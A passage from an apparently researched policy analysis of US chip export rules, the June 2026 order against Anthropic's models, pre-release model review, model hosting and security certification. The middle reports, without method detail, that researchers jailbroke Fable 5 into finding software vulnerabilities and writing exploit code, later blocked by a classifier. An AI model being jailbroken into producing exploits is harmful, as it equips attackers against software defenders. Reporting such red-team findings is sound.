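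For sales from 19 November onwards, suppliers must warn buyers about this. Shipments already on their way could continue under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days.

Data centres that were already serving restricted customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. A pending application is not enough. The requirement applies to data centres that provide a "significant volume" of computing power, a term BIS has not defined. WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12 million TPP threshold, but an operator just below it cannot be sure it is exempt.

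BIS has limited power over an uncooperative operator in another country, but it can stop that operator from getting more American chips. According to The Vanguard USA, the Commerce Department has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It could restrict imports from them or put companies on its Entity List, which would severely limit those companies' access to American technology. An operator that expects to replace its chips every few years has a strong reason to comply.

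### New licence destinations

The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS considers illegal shipments to China more likely to pass through these countries than through most others, and it can add countries to the list. National Law Review (2026) reports that BIS will weigh each country's export controls and its cooperation on enforcement when deciding on applications. A careful operator may therefore have to wait for a licence because its government's customs service is weak.

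Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent do not need this licence if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. The reports must identify the buyer, its parent company, the destination, any further end users, and the type and number of chips. If an American cloud company and an Indonesian one planned identical data centres in Jakarta, only the Indonesian company would have to wait for a licence. The American company might therefore be able to add capacity for customers there sooner.

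Malaysia's trade minister responded in November by saying that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. These disclosures could help Malaysia persuade BIS to approve licences, but they would also show how far an American rule can influence another country's regulation.

The UAE has a separate arrangement in which companies on its approved list still do not need a licence for the destination. Under the July rule, however, approval does not override controls based on the end use or end user. G42 or Microsoft could therefore install a large cluster in Abu Dhabi without a licence, but would need one to rent more than 12 million TPP of it to Chinese companies.

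### From site security to customer checks

The new rule is mostly about who a data centre's customers are, while the earlier rules, including the VEU programme, covered more than how secure the data centre was.

| Measure | Security of the site | Customers | Model weights | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre VEU, 2024 | Physical, cyber and personnel security | BIS could require details | No separate control | Abolished |
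| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Detailed obligations for approved operators | Limits on renting chips to train the most capable models | Licence or secure storage | Never enforced, then rescinded |
| UAE rule, July 2026 | No public standard | Every end user needs approval | No separate control | In force |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | No general standard | Ownership checks and a computing threshold | Earlier control removed | In force |

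The Biden administration's measures covered both security and customers. The Validated End User (VEU) review covered customer details. The Diffusion Rule also made many recipients in favoured countries promise not to rent chips to companies from outside those countries for training the most capable models without permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security. The Trump administration kept and strengthened the customer checks but abolished the public security requirements. Its November rule formally ended the data centre VEU programme and the control on model weights, although the general VEU programme remains.

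BIS can still put security conditions in an individual licence, as it did for G42 and Humain, but only where a licence is required. A German operator with no restricted customers can usually buy the latest chips without one, so no export rule sets a minimum standard for its locks, staff or encryption.

The two kinds of check deal with different dangers. Customer checks would catch a data centre that had excellent guards and encryption but rented all its chips to a Chinese AI company, but they would miss one that served only British hospitals and left its model weights poorly protected from theft. Apart from one-off measures such as the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, protection for American model weights abroad now depends mainly on the companies that own them and the contracts they sign.

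### Official reasons and industry objections

BIS says the rule stops companies from renting computing power to get around existing limits on physical shipments. The argument is reasonable because a ban on sales achieves much less if a Chinese customer can rent a chip in Malaysia that does the same calculations as one in Shanghai.

Renting chips gives the United States some advantages over selling them. The chips stay outside China, and the operator can see who is using them and cut a customer off. These advantages depend on the operator knowing its customers and being willing to act, which helps explain why BIS emphasised checks so heavily. They may also give BIS reason to license some rentals instead of refusing them all.

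The government's wider policy allows for some sales of advanced chips to China. In January 2026 BIS agreed to consider, case by case, sales to China of chips below 21,000 TPP, such as Nvidia's H200. The buyer must screen its own customers, an independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the sale must not reduce supplies for American buyers. When the November rule came out, President Trump said selling less advanced chips was "a good thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. A Chinese company might therefore get permission to buy H200s for a site in China while it waits for permission to keep renting them in Singapore.

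Industry's complaints about the new rule are mainly practical. Operators have to measure computing power across all their restricted customers, trace ownership through several companies and obtain licences within 90 days, even though the rule leaves important terms undefined. Holland & Knight expect the rule to add significant burdens for chip designers, exporters, data centres and cloud providers. These law firms identify real gaps in the rule, though they also earn money by helping clients comply. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could clarify the terms, but companies have to comply in the meantime.

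In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chip manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million over illegal exports to China. The case did not involve rented computing power, but it shows how large penalties for export violations can be.

### Whether BIS has the legal authority

BIS's power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. A customer who rents a chip over the internet receives none of these. WilmerHale points out that BIS used to tell cloud companies that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing power.

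The rule avoids this difficulty by regulating the hardware. A licence is required to ship a chip to a data centre with certain customers, or to change an exported chip's use. BIS has long restricted goods according to their end use, and calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". This argument is stronger for new shipments, which cross a border, than for a data centre that lawfully imported its chips years ago and still serves the same customers. WilmerHale note that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition such a data centre's operator would break by continuing without a licence.

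BIS's earlier support for the Remote Access Security Act also weakens the case that it already has power over remote access through cloud services, because the bill would expressly extend the 2018 law to cover such access. A defender could answer that agencies often ask Congress to confirm a power they think they have, so as to avoid a court case. Li reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026.

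BIS's claim about the 2023 control is harder to defend. The agency says its restriction on chips "for" Chinese companies has always covered a data centre used mainly by one such company, and it advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves. National Law Review points out that the 2023 text did not expressly mention computing services, and many companies in Asia had thought renting computing power to Chinese companies was legal. A court might be reluctant to penalise a company for not following an interpretation that BIS explained three years later.

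A challenge would be hard to bring, because the 2018 act exempts export controls from much of the ordinary procedure for making and reviewing federal rules. Many affected operators are foreign companies that depend on BIS for future chips, so they may prefer to apply for a licence rather than sue.

Congress could settle much of the dispute by passing the Remote Access Security Act, but the bill was still pending in the Senate in November. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

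Another bill, the Chip Security Act, would require exported advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. This could reveal a chip that a smuggler had moved to China, but not a Chinese customer using a chip that had stayed in Malaysia. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, opposes the bill. It argued in a March 2026 statement that Congress should not impose untested and possibly unworkable mechanisms, and that these could undermine foreign buyers' trust in American chips (SIA, 2026).

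## How model controls and hosting decisions limit what customers abroad can use

A foreign data centre can have all the chips it needs and still lose access to the model its customers want. In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to two AI models directly. AI companies also limit where they run their models and who may buy them.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong protections against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer protections and was available only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, a group that uses Anthropic's models to defend important software.

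On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. This may be because US export law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as an export to that person's home country.

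The letter did not bar Americans, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available. A business in Lisbon that had just moved its work to Fable 5 could go back to an older model, but it had no time to prepare.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, calls this the first known use of US export controls of this kind. Even the AI Diffusion Rule would have let foreigners send questions to a model in the United States.

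The government's stated concern was a jailbreak, a way to get round the model's safeguards, not data centre security or the theft of weights. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities, and the model wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. In the CNN report *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, Gold says the jailbreak was thought to give Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos.

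Anthropic disagreed, reporting that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the order kept foreigners from something they could easily get elsewhere. But Anthropic had a strong interest in downplaying the problem, and the government's letter contained no details that would let outsiders compare the two accounts.

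### How access came back

American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore it to US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to MeriTalk. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts their number at about 100. When the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

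Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after about 19 days offline. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before, so the service is slightly more restricted for customers.

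Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The word "approve" seems at odds with the government's statement earlier the same month that it was not creating a licensing system for AI models.

### GPT-5.6 and releases to approved partners

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, but only to a small group of partners. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, quotes OpenAI as saying that the US government had asked it to start with a limited release. OpenAI had told the government who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch.

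The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, so the restriction lasted at least 12 days. OpenAI went along with the request but said in a statement quoted by Gold that it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default".

A delay before launch is less disruptive than a shutdown afterwards, because nobody has yet built anything on the model. But partners who get early access can use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their software before anyone else has it. A bank in Madrid that is not a partner has to wait for the launch, even if it runs the same software as an American bank that is a partner.

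### Review before release under Executive Order 14409

President Trump had signed an order on reviewing models before release on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also known as Executive Order 14409, told officials to design a voluntary process with these steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model", using a classified test.
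2. The developer gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together.

The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, and the order does not limit how long those partners can have it to themselves, so the public could wait longer than 30 days. The total delay could still be short, since a developer can give the government a model to test and finish other work in the meantime.

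The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress argues that the process is voluntary in name only, because every developer saw the action against Anthropic, and OpenAI complied with a government request two weeks later. It accepts that the action may have been legitimate, but objects to the secrecy and the lack of authority from Congress.

The two June cases partly support the argument. A company that has watched a competitor suddenly lose its best product is likely to treat a request almost as an order. But both cases came before officials had finished the framework, so they are weaker evidence of how it has worked since.

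Officials reportedly finished the White House's framework for testing AI models in early August. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not released it, and according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unpublished on 13 October. Conner points out that this secrecy leaves it unclear whether developers may share covered models with foreign governments. A ministry abroad therefore can't tell whether it could ever be a trusted partner.

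Private companies abroad have a similar problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that no public criteria exist for trusted partners, and that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The paper recommends that NIST publish criteria and that independent research centres assess the evaluation standards. Published criteria would at least let a foreign power company find out whether it was eligible.

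The framework mainly affects closed models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework does not restrict open models after release. Anyone can download an open model's weights, so a customer abroad can keep running its own copy whatever the US government later tells the developer. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that many of the best open models are Chinese. Rules that make American closed models less reliable for foreigners could therefore help China's AI companies.

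In late September the administration made a separate agreement with six AI companies, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a one-page voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. At a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These commitments concern how models behave and don't give customers abroad any right to use the models.

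### Where providers run their models

A company that describes its service as "available in Europe" may mean that it sells the service there, stores conversations there, or processes them there on local chips. Only local processing requires a working copy of the model in the region, so a provider can store conversations in Europe while processing them elsewhere.

In November 2025, OpenAI let business customers choose to store their data in one of ten places, including Europe, Singapore and the UAE. For ChatGPT, the choice did not guarantee that the model would process questions in the same place. A hospital whose lawyers require patient data to stay in the EU would also need a guarantee that the data is processed there.

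Cloud companies give customers more specific choices about where their requests are processed. On Amazon Bedrock, a customer can keep requests within a group of European data centres or let Amazon send them to any region with spare chips. Under Anthropic's late 2025 pricing, the restricted option cost about 10 percent more for its newer models on Amazon's and Google's clouds. Global routing is cheaper because the provider can use idle chips in one country when those in another are busy.

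The same model can also come with different promises in different products. Microsoft promises to process most European business customers' data within the EU, but in January 2026 it excluded Anthropic's models in its Copilot assistant from that promise. It switched those models off by default for customers in the EU and the UK, although an administrator could turn them on. An organisation could therefore pay for a product advertised as including Claude and find that its own data rules prevented staff from using Claude.

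New models often reach some services later than others. After the June controls ended, Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July but promised customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft only that it would return there "as quickly as possible". A European public body that buys through one of those clouds because the cloud has the right security assessment may therefore get a model later than a private company that buys directly from Anthropic.

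The delay varies too much for one figure to be useful. A cloud company has to find enough suitable chips in the region, install the model and test it, and a government customer may also need a security review. With preparation this can be fast, as when AWS offered Fable 5.1 in GovCloud. Customers in a small country with few advanced chips are likely to wait longer, and the model owner may decide that they don't justify another copy of the weights.

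### Which customers providers refuse

AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of countries where they offer their services, and neither company's list includes China or Russia. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking software developers in unsupported places, including China, from connecting to its models.

A Chinese company can get around a location check by using a subsidiary in Singapore. In September 2025 Anthropic therefore also barred companies more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, wherever they operate. It argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to develop competing models through distillation.

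Anthropic's policy is stricter in some ways than the export rule of November 2026. It has no equivalent of the 12 million TPP threshold, so a Chinese-owned shop in Paris with five employees cannot buy even one subscription under its terms. The shop could still rent a few chips and run an open model on them.

Ownership checks can also be hard to carry out, because a company may have several layers of shareholders, and a customer who buys Claude through a reseller may never deal with Anthropic. A reseller abroad will probably have to ask its own customers who owns them.

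### What model owners require of hosting partners

Companies say much less about the security they demand from the operators that host their model weights, and the detailed terms are in private contracts. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company, at its higher security level, to document how its models would stay protected in third-party environments. It did not list the locks, staff checks or encryption methods that partners should adopt.

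An operator in Spain or Malaysia that wants to host a closed model has to negotiate with each model owner, because there is no published test like FedRAMP that it could prepare for. A large American cloud company has an advantage because the model owner already trusts it with model weights at other sites and can use similar arrangements at a new one.

A model owner may refuse to have its model hosted in a country even when the data centre operator there has met every government rule. Confidential computing may persuade some owners to agree, as it persuaded Google to allow Gemini on disconnected systems. Others may prefer to serve the country from a well-protected site they already have in a neighbouring one.

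### The threat to tax data centres abroad

On 20 November 2026, the day after the new chip rule took effect, President Trump threatened to stop American companies from building data centres in other countries. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him as saying that companies could still build abroad but would pay "a tremendous tax". He said he had not yet told his own officials. The Associated Press reported that he gave no details of how he would enforce it.

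Trump said his administration would not allow a planned data centre in Finland. TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'* links this to Google's planned investment there and adds that Meta and Anthropic have plans in Canada. IBTimes UK's *Can Trump Actually Impose a 'Tremendous Tax' on US Tech Firms* (2026) notes that Trump did not name Google as a target, and that Google's €13 billion investment in Finland also covers energy projects and local partnerships.

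Trump's threat has apparently not become a formal measure. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and Trump named no law that would let him act alone. IBTimes UK adds that a tariff would be an odd measure to use, since a building in Finland is not an import. The Supreme Court also ruled in 2026 that the president cannot use an emergency powers law to impose tariffs. After January 2027, he would need help from a Congress that Democrats control.

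Trump's main argument is that China "will take all of" the data centres that go abroad. Chinese companies have rented chips abroad, but keeping data centres in the United States would not by itself stop them from renting chips in Virginia. If American companies left Finland or Malaysia, local operators might take their place, and Washington would have less influence over them.

A stronger security argument is that a company can protect weights better at a few sites in a country with a supportive government. The Iranian strikes on data centres in the Gulf and RAND's warning about hostile intelligence services both support caution about some locations, but they are poor reasons to treat Finland and the UAE alike.

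Companies also have practical reasons to build abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers* notes that some governments require certain data to stay in their territory, so American providers would lose customers bound by those rules if they could not build there. It also reports more than 500 local moratoriums on data centres in the United States, which make it harder to build everything at home.

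The delay from hosting a model far away matters little for chatbots, but more for AI agents that make many requests in a row. Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the round trip of roughly 30,000 kilometres between Kuala Lumpur and Virginia takes at least 0.15 seconds. Somebody who waits several seconds for a chatbot's answer will hardly notice. An AI agent in Virginia that has to consult a database in Kuala Lumpur 200 times in a row would lose at least 30 seconds.

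Some American analysts see building abroad as a way to keep other countries aligned with the United States. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended continuing to build secure data centres with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to keep those countries from overtaking the United States in computing. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, argue that democracies have little time to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. A tax that covered Canada and Finland would make it harder for democracies to do this together.

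Trump's threat may already affect foreign customers' plans. David Bach, president of the Swiss business school IMD, said in The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026) that unpredictable US policy was a risk for the Gulf but also a "tremendous opportunity" to attract companies that want stability. That is plausible for offices and storage but less convincing for frontier AI, because the chips and most of the leading closed models would still come from the United States.

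### Three hypothetical buyers

The following buyers are invented. Each wants a frontier model in December 2026.

- A French public agency wants to summarise sensitive case files, and government policy requires it to use a service with SecNumCloud qualification.
- An Emirati ministry wants an assistant for internal documents that must stay in the UAE.
- A Malaysian-owned cloud firm has 1,500 Nvidia H100 chips and rents 900 of them to a tenant whose parent company is in Shenzhen. The firm wants to buy newer chips and offer a frontier model to all its customers.

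A buyer's own rules can also limit which providers it uses. The French agency can't use the ordinary versions of Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini for these files, because their American providers fail the ownership test. It needs a qualified operator such as S3NS or Outscale. The Emirati ministry can use an American provider, but only one that stores and processes its documents in the UAE. The Malaysian firm is assumed to need no national accreditation for its private customers.

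The French operators can usually buy American chips without a licence, provided they don't rent large amounts of computing to restricted customers. In the UAE, the ministry, Microsoft and G42 are all on the approved list. Operators that aren't on the list need a licence, but Legal 500's briefing *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS starts from a presumption of approval. G42's approval expires on 6 April 2027, so the ministry should ask what would happen to planned expansions after that date.

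The Malaysian firm needs a licence for its new chips, whoever its customers are. It also has a problem with the chips it already owns:

900 × 15,832 = 14,248,800 TPP

This is above 12 million, so the firm must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or reduce the tenant's share. Cutting the tenant to 757 chips would put it just under the threshold. However, BIS interprets the older 2023 control as covering a data centre where a Chinese-owned company uses more than half the computing power, which lowers the limit to 750 of the firm's 1,500 chips. If the firm is also an Nvidia partner, and Nvidia counts services by the number of chips, Chinese customers can use no more than 49 percent, or 735 chips.

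The firm would therefore have to take at least 165 chips away from its tenant to pass all three tests without a licence. Under Nvidia's condition, any chips rented to another Chinese-owned customer would count towards the same 735.

S3NS can offer the French agency a closed American model only if the model's owner agrees. The agency can avoid this problem by using Mistral's models on Outscale, but it still has to check that the qualification covers the particular AI service.

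The Emirati ministry has a better chance of using an American model. Microsoft said in November 2025 that its chips in the UAE provided access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI is also a partner in Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi. The ministry should confirm which version it would get and whether its questions would be sent abroad during busy periods. It also has to choose between keeping every copy of its data in the UAE and storing a backup abroad, out of range of another attack.

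The Malaysian firm probably can't get a closed model's weights, but it may be able to resell access to a model that runs in someone else's data centre. It would have to block its Chinese-owned tenant from Claude. The tenant could use an open model such as Kimi on the chips it rents, and those chips would count towards the limits whatever model they ran.

**US controls on models.** No order like the one in June is known to be in force, but all three buyers may have to wait for a new model while the US government and trusted partners use it first. The threatened tax does not yet affect any of them. If it became law, the Emirati ministry would be the most exposed, because it depends on American companies continuing to invest in the UAE.

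| Buyer | What remains | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| French agency | Mistral's models on a qualified cloud; an American model on S3NS if its owner agrees | Whether the qualification covers the AI service |
| Emirati ministry | An American model that runs in the UAE; an open model on local machines | Where processing happens, and where the backup is |
| Malaysian firm | Resold access to an American model for most customers; open models for the Chinese-owned tenant, on at most 735 chips without a licence | Who owns each customer |

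A second order like June's could remove the American closed models from every row of this table overnight. Mistral's models and open models already on local machines would keep working. S3NS might be technically able to keep an American model running, since it operates the machines itself, but Thales does business in the United States and would have strong reasons to obey the order.

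## Whether accreditation shows that a service is secure

A ministry can test an AI model before buying the service, but it has no similar way to judge how well the provider protects its systems. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained what can happen in such a market, using second-hand cars as his example. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one will pay only an average price. Owners of good cars don't want to sell at that price, so more and more of the cars on offer are bad. A cloud provider that spends heavily on security has a similar problem if a careless rival can make the same promises and charge less.

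Accreditation is meant to let careful providers prove their quality. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence argued that a degree could give employers useful information about a job applicant even if the applicant had learned nothing at university, provided that able people found degrees easier to get. A security mark can work in the same way if secure firms can get it at much lower cost than insecure ones.

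### When a mark separates secure firms from insecure ones

Suppose certification costs a secure firm $1 million and an insecure firm $4 million, and only certified firms can win a contract. The contract's value here is its profit before the cost of certification.

| Value of the contract | Secure firm's net gain | Insecure firm's net gain | Who gets certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | −$0.5 million | −$3.5 million | Neither |
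| $2 million | $1 million | −$2 million | Only the secure firm |
| $5 million | $4 million | $1 million | Both |

Certification distinguishes a secure firm from an insecure one when the contract is worth between $1 million and $4 million. Above $4 million, both firms want to be certified. If 80 of 100 firms are secure and all 100 get certified, a buyer who picks a certified firm has an 80 percent chance of getting a secure one, the same as if no firm were certified.

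A FedRAMP certification can lead to contracts with many agencies, so it may be worth much more than any single contract. That makes it more tempting to insecure firms, so the assessment has to be harder to pass if certification is to stay informative about a service's security.

The effect on buyers also depends on how the insecure firm spends its extra $3 million. If it repairs its systems, both firms end up certified and secure, and buyers are better off even though they can no longer use the mark to tell the firms apart. If it pays consultants to describe safeguards that don't work, buyers gain nothing.

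If an audit mostly checks documents, an insecure firm can pass cheaply by writing policies that nobody follows. Suppose this costs it $1.5 million, while a secure firm can pass for $1 million. The insecure firm would still make $500,000 on a $2 million contract, so accreditation would distinguish secure firms from insecure ones only for contracts worth between $1 million and $1.5 million.

Testing security in practice can restore the difference between secure and insecure applicants, because a firm that fails loses its $1.5 million and gets no contract. Cheating becomes unprofitable for the $2 million contract once the tests catch more than 25 percent of insecure applicants, and for the $5 million contract once they catch more than 70 percent.

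### Website trust seals

Researchers usually can't see hidden quality any better than buyers can. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, avoided this problem by using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor gave each site's sign-up form a different email address to measure the junk mail that followed, and installed each site's downloads on a separate virtual computer to look for spyware. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, compared its results with the membership lists of two organisations that sold privacy seals to websites.

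| Seal | Untrustworthy sites among those with the seal | Untrustworthy sites among those without it |
|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 50 of 924 (5.4%) | 13,148 of 528,457 (2.5%) |
| BBBOnLine | 3 of 287 (1.0%) | 13,196 of 529,094 (2.5%) |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it, even after Edelman controlled for popularity and type of site. BBBOnLine's members were more trustworthy than average, but the difference was not statistically significant because only three of them were untrustworthy.

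In the worked example, both firms gain equally from the contract. But a dishonest site may gain more from a seal than an honest site that people already trust, which would explain how a seal could attract mostly dishonest applicants. TRUSTe relied largely on what applicants told it, so its seal was also easy to get. BBBOnLine checked applicants in more detail, but the process was slow, few sites joined, and BBBOnLine eventually closed the seal to new applicants.

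TRUSTe (2006) replied to an early version of Edelman's study that 12 percent of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something before being certified. Both accounts could be right, because TRUSTe's rules concerned privacy and didn't limit how many emails a site sent or what software it offered. A site could therefore correct its privacy policy and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman was measuring what users took the seal to mean, which was broader than what TRUSTe had promised.

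A FedRAMP assessment is far more thorough than a TRUSTe review was, so the TRUSTe percentages are weak evidence about cloud services. But cloud providers also pay the firms that assess them, and buyers may think a certificate covers more than it does.

### The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme

Cyber Essentials, which the UK government launched in 2014, covers five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, user access, protection from malicious software, and prompt updates. At the ordinary level an organisation assesses itself and a certification body reviews the answers. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent technical tests. Some government contracts require certification.

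Such, Ciholas and colleagues, in *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, took a random sample of 200 known software vulnerabilities and found that 137 applied to at least one of four small British firms. They judged that the five Cyber Essentials controls would fully deal with 95 of these, partly deal with 40 and leave 2 untouched. In 38 of the 40 partial cases, the firm would have been exposed until a supplier released a fix. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), an official study for the UK's technology ministry (DSIT), reports this result as "99%" of vulnerabilities mitigated, counting the partial cases as successes.

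Such and colleagues worked from interviews and reviews of each firm's systems, and assumed that the firms applied the controls almost perfectly. In *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) instead reconstructed 45 real breaches from a security company's incident reports and looked for the points where a control could have stopped the attacker. The five controls could have stopped most attacks at the start, but once an intruder was inside, organisations often also needed backups, logging and monitoring.

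Both studies are good evidence for the controls but weaker evidence for the certificate, because neither compared certified organisations with uncertified ones. Insurance data allows that comparison. The UK government announced in February 2026 that organisations with Cyber Essentials had made 92 percent fewer insurance claims the previous year, "proving it works". An earlier official figure, based on 2022 claims, showed that they made 80 percent fewer claims than other organisations with the same policy.

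DSIT's survey supports the objection that careful organisations are more likely to get certified. Certified organisations rated their worry about attacks at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for those that had never been certified, and thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls anyway.

This is a serious objection to the claim that certification made these organisations safer, but it matters much less to a buyer, who wants to know whether certified firms are safer, whatever the reason. On Spence's argument, a certification mark can be informative even if earning it changes nothing about the firm. The insurance figures are therefore better evidence that certification identifies safer firms than that it makes firms safer. They may become weaker evidence as more firms get certified because they are required to. Government contracts were already the main reason 35 percent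 of the certified organisations surveyed had sought certification.

*Mind the security gap*, a master's dissertation (Cooper, 2023), concludes that neither level of Cyber Essentials works as independent assurance, and includes worked examples of how to cheat at each. It begins with the Scottish Environment Protection Agency, which held Cyber Essentials Plus when it suffered a major attack in December 2020. One breach can't establish whether the certification works, since even a good one only makes breaches less likely. Cyber Essentials is also designed to stop common, unsophisticated attacks, so success against those would not show that a data centre could keep out a hostile state.

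### The 2023 Microsoft intrusion

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China got into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people in the United States, the UK and elsewhere. They took about 60,000 messages from the US State Department alone. These details come from the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and private experts.

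When someone logs in to their email, Microsoft's system issues a digital pass and signs it with a secret key. The hackers had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016, so they could sign their own passes. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw let it open business and government accounts too. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021, but after an outage that year it stopped replacing such keys by hand and had not finished a system to replace them automatically. Nine months after discovering the intrusion, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had got the key.

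One of the services they entered was Microsoft's Government Community Cloud (GCC), which FedRAMP had approved for data of moderate sensitivity, according to ProPublica. An assessor could have checked every FedRAMP requirement properly and still missed the problem. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that government rules "do not consistently require sound practices around key management or token issuance". (A token is the digital pass.)

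The board also found that Google, Amazon and Oracle had built defences into their login systems that Microsoft lacked. A buyer could not have learned this from FedRAMP status, because all four companies had certified services. Certification showed that each company met a common minimum, which did not include these defences.

The stolen key is especially worrying for customers abroad because it could open almost any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, anywhere in the world. Government and commercial customers had different contracts and in some cases different certifications, but depended on the same login system.

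### How FedRAMP came to approve GCC High

GCC High is a more restricted Microsoft service for sensitive government work, with email and the Teams meeting software. The Justice Department approved it for its own use in early 2020, and FedRAMP began its review that April. ProPublica later reconstructed what happened from internal documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

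FedRAMP's reviewers wanted diagrams of how data moved through the service and where Microsoft encrypted it. They suggested starting with email and never got beyond it. By October 2023 they had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 detailed technical sessions. According to a former reviewer, Coalfire and Kratos, two firms Microsoft had hired to assess the service, privately told FedRAMP that it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed. FedRAMP ended the review and told Microsoft it would have to start again.

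Microsoft objected, and the Justice Department, which already depended on the service, supported it. In 2024 FedRAMP's new director restarted the review with a different team. That team reviewed only two of the many services in the package, found basic problems with how Microsoft looked for and fixed vulnerabilities, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024, largely because several agencies were already using it.

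In the worked example, a firm has to earn the mark before it can win the contract, but Microsoft won customers during the review, helped by a public listing that described the service as "in process". The longer the review lasted, the more agencies a refusal would have disrupted, and a mark is very weak evidence of security if refusing it would be too disruptive.

Microsoft told ProPublica that it had supplied comprehensive documentation, and its main representative in the talks blamed the fact that no standard existed for the diagrams. Kratos denied that it would ever approve a product it couldn't fully vet. ProPublica did not report that anyone had stolen data through the gaps the reviewers worried about, so GCC High may be quite secure, but the reviewers couldn't tell whether it was.

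FedRAMP did attach a report that listed the shortcomings and warned of unknown risks, so an agency that read the whole package would have learned much more than one that only looked for the word "authorized".

GSA, which runs FedRAMP, now says the programme's role is to give agencies enough information to judge a cloud service's security, "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough". White House guidance from 2024 had described a more demanding role, in which FedRAMP's experts would check providers' security claims. A buyer who treats certification as a judgement that a service is secure is assuming more than GSA claims.

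### How buyers abroad use security marks

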